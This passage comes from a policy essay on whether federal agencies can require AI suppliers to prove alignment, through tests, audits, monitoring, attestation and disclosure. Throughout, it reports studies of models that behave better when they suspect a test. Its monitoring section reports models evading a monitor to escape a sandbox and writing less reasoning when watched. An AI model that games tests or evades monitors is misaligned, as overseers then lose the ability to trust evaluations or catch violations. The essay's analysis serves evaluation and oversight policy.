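Thin but worrying evidence suggests that a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut they were not supposed to take. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results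 very tentative.

Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal state to look for the same effect. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, these tools linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the system card gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Awareness could do either. Mythos 5 may have behaved worse in AISI's hacking test because it thought its targets were simulated. XenoSpectrum reports that newer Anthropic models have behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether to credit improved training or awareness of the test.

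Counting how often a model's output mentions a test may also miss cases in which the model detects one without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open-weight models wrote with internal signals that distinguish tests from real use. The correlation between the two was weak, never exceeding 0.19. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, so the result may not apply to those.

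Passing a test is much weaker evidence of alignment if misaligned models can recognize the test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models on the market would covertly disobey their operators, and the other 900 are aligned and pass. If the test catches 90 of the bad models, 10 of the 910 models that pass are bad, or about 1%. Now suppose the bad models recognize the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever they do. The test then catches only 18, and 82 of the 982 models that pass are bad, or about 8%. An agency choosing a model at random would face a 10% risk, so the certificate would barely reduce it. Repeating the test would not help if the same models recognized it every time.

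Tests of software features do not have this problem unless the maker has programmed the product to cheat. A firewall that blocks a forbidden connection in the laboratory will normally block the same connection at an agency. That result still applies even if the evaluators failed to try some other connection. A model that behaves well in the laboratory may do so only in situations that look like tests, and the agency wants to know how it behaves in all other situations.

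Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thought it was in a simulation, so in a contract, tests are better at showing a breach than at proving compliance.

### Government evaluators

Judging by the Orange Book centre's record, government evaluation would have a long queue and trouble hiring experienced staff. The federal AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently CAISI), is in a similar position. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. If an evaluator costs $250,000 a year, the whole budget would pay for 40, with nothing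 left for computing.

Congress could enlarge the centre. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorize funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The government could also use outside evaluators. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and one run by MITRE, which also supplied some of the Orange Book's evaluators. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Liu's proposal concerns the executive order of June 2026, under which the government tests models for hacking ability. The order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, and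 Liu wants an outside body to catch errors. Liu does not propose that the centres test alignment. They could in principle do so, but it would require different skills.

The best reply to the Orange Book's record is that agencies have records of their own work, which private laboratories lack. AISI used logs of its staff's programming sessions with an AI tool to build simulated sessions with the same tasks. Even the model best at telling the simulations from the real sessions was right only 62% of the time. An agency could test a model on realistic copies of old benefit claims in the same way. But in AISI's tests, the models still tended to recognize the scenarios that offered a chance for sabotage, which matter most for this requirement.

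### Private laboratories and annual audits

Under the second draft, a published profile might list 50 situations in which a model has an opportunity to deceive its operator. If the Common Criteria are a guide, suppliers would choose lenient laboratories, and certificates would cover old versions tested in artificial settings. Publishing the profile would also let developers train on the situations it lists. A firewall vendor that fixes its product to pass a published test has usually improved the product, but a model trained on the 50 situations may only have learned to recognize them. The laboratory would therefore need to keep its test cases secret and change them often.

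It would also have to work fast. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026), and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Common Criteria certification would take far too long, and even a five-week review like FedRAMP's would have taken longer than the three weeks between the first two releases.

Outside evaluators already work at this pace, but they examine less. METR (2026), an independent organization that tests AI models, had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and assessed the model's ability to do AI research rather than its alignment. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September but were not published until 9 November. By then, METR was referring readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information.

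Nobody seems to have published a count of the people who could do this work. The three AISI papers of 2026 on alignment and monitoring, including *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), have only 14 authors between them, though AISI probably employs more evaluators than that. The Pentagon's CMMC programme had 633 certified assessors for a much simpler job, and GAO still doubted that they were enough.

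Illinois is about to create more demand for AI auditors. A law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026 requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois is the first state to require this, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later (WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm blog). The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it publishes under the law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

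The Illinois audits will check whether a developer complies with the state law's requirements for a safety framework, so a clean report will not certify that any particular model is aligned. At Anthropic's recent pace, a developer could release several models between audits. The developer also hires the auditor, as vendors do under the Common Criteria. A federal agency could still ask a supplier for its audit report, which would save the cost of a second audit and show whether the company follows its own testing procedures.

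In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse to address the conflict of interest. It would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit, so developers could no longer shop for a lenient one. Auditors as a group would still depend on the industry's fees, and developers could leave the scheme if they found the audits too strict.

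Some evaluators resist pressure to approve a model. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's output so often referred to being tested that the results would have been unreliable. A laboratory whose income depended on issuing certificates might have found it harder to decline.

### Monitoring after authorization

The third draft relies less on tests before deployment, which is an advantage if models recognize when they are being tested. The supplier would log the benefits agent's actions, and a second AI model could check each one against the agency's instructions. A hidden violation would then appear as a mismatch between the agent's reports and the log.

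In tests AISI reported in December, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to contain them, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. These results measure the model's ability to escape rather than its inclination to, because the researchers had told it to escape and had switched off its safeguards. The monitor almost always caught escapes that required the most complicated actions.

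A monitor can also read a model's written reasoning, but models increasingly do not need to write it down. Without written steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when they knew a monitor was watching. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still calls monitors a core approach to stopping agents before they cause harm, and finds them useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

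Agencies may also come to depend on a product before anyone finds its problems, as FedRAMP's experience with Microsoft's GCC High suggests. An official who had come to rely on the benefits agent might accept a few unexplained log entries rather than return to manual processing. The best remedy is to limit this dependence from the start. The agency could keep a second supplier ready and let the agent reject claims only after it has proved reliable on simpler tasks. The agency could also store the logs itself and set its own alerts, like the one that exposed the Exchange Online intrusion.

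### A signature

Attestation would be the easiest requirement to draft, and probably the easiest to satisfy without learning anything about the model. The history of the software attestation form suggests the wording would be hedged and nobody would check it. The False Claims Act does not cover honest mistakes, and even a careful developer may not know what its model will do. An executive who described the risk as "very low" in spring 2026 could have been sincere and still had to revise the statement by September.

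Developers know what tests they have run, what those tests found and which incidents their staff have reported. The fourth draft therefore asks an executive for a statement listing every covert violation the company knows of. If an internal message showed that engineers had found an unlisted violation a month earlier, the statement would be false, and an employee could prove it, as former employees did with Illumina and Georgia Tech. A company that tests less will have less to list, so the contract would also have to specify a minimum amount of testing.

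### Published results

Leading developers already publish much of what the fifth draft requires in their system cards. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) goes further and sets out an argument in numbered claims. For example, it argues that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. An agency official can challenge this kind of argument claim by claim, which is not possible with a certificate.

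Judging by SBOMs, disclosures will probably be inconsistent, and few agencies will read them. In tests of Mythos 5.2, AISI's 96% counts cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, while Anthropic's 43% counts cases in which that awareness appears to have shaped a choice. If one supplier reported the first measure and another reported the second, an official could not use the figures to tell which model was safer. A disclosure rule would need common definitions, which could take years to develop. The current minimum elements for SBOMs came five years after the first.

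Agencies do not have to do all the reading themselves. Outsiders such as cheema found gaps in the system card within three days of its release, without access to the model. When a document is public, every buyer can use what one good reader finds. This works only for results the developer is willing to publish.

### Safety, paperwork or politics

The argument for using procurement is that most testing of frontier models is voluntary. Anthropic bypassed AISI for the first time when it released Mythos 5.1 without sending the model there for testing (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). In September 2026 President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but the administration has not said how it will monitor them. A contract can make such promises enforceable, and OMB and Congress have already turned to purchasing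 rules to address some AI risks.

Garcia, Siegel Singh and Liu all want independent assessment, but none of them proposes a purchasing rule. Contracts could still help the clearinghouse by giving developers a reason to opt in, if federal agencies bought only from developers that had done so. That incentive would be weak for a company like Anthropic, which earns little from the government, unless other customers began asking for the same audits.

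Critics can argue that agencies would end up collecting documents without assessing them. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, but that the judgement is then "a function of vibes". He thinks most of these decisions are good, and he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low. But a contracting officer with no background in AI would find it hard to tell a good judgement from a bad one, and might check only that the document had arrived.

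The objection about political conformity comes from experience with the existing rules. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Will of FedScoop that GSA's retreat from the "unbiased AI principles" showed how unworkable they were "both technically and contractually". If an alignment rule let officials decide what good values are, they could use it to put political pressure on suppliers, as Anex-Ries fears they might with GSA's clause. The requirement here is narrower, since a hidden rejection of a benefit claim violates it whatever the model's politics.

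The testers could also come under political pressure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more prominence and money. Garcia and Siegel Singh expect recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent, which is one reason they want private auditors to do the testing under government oversight.
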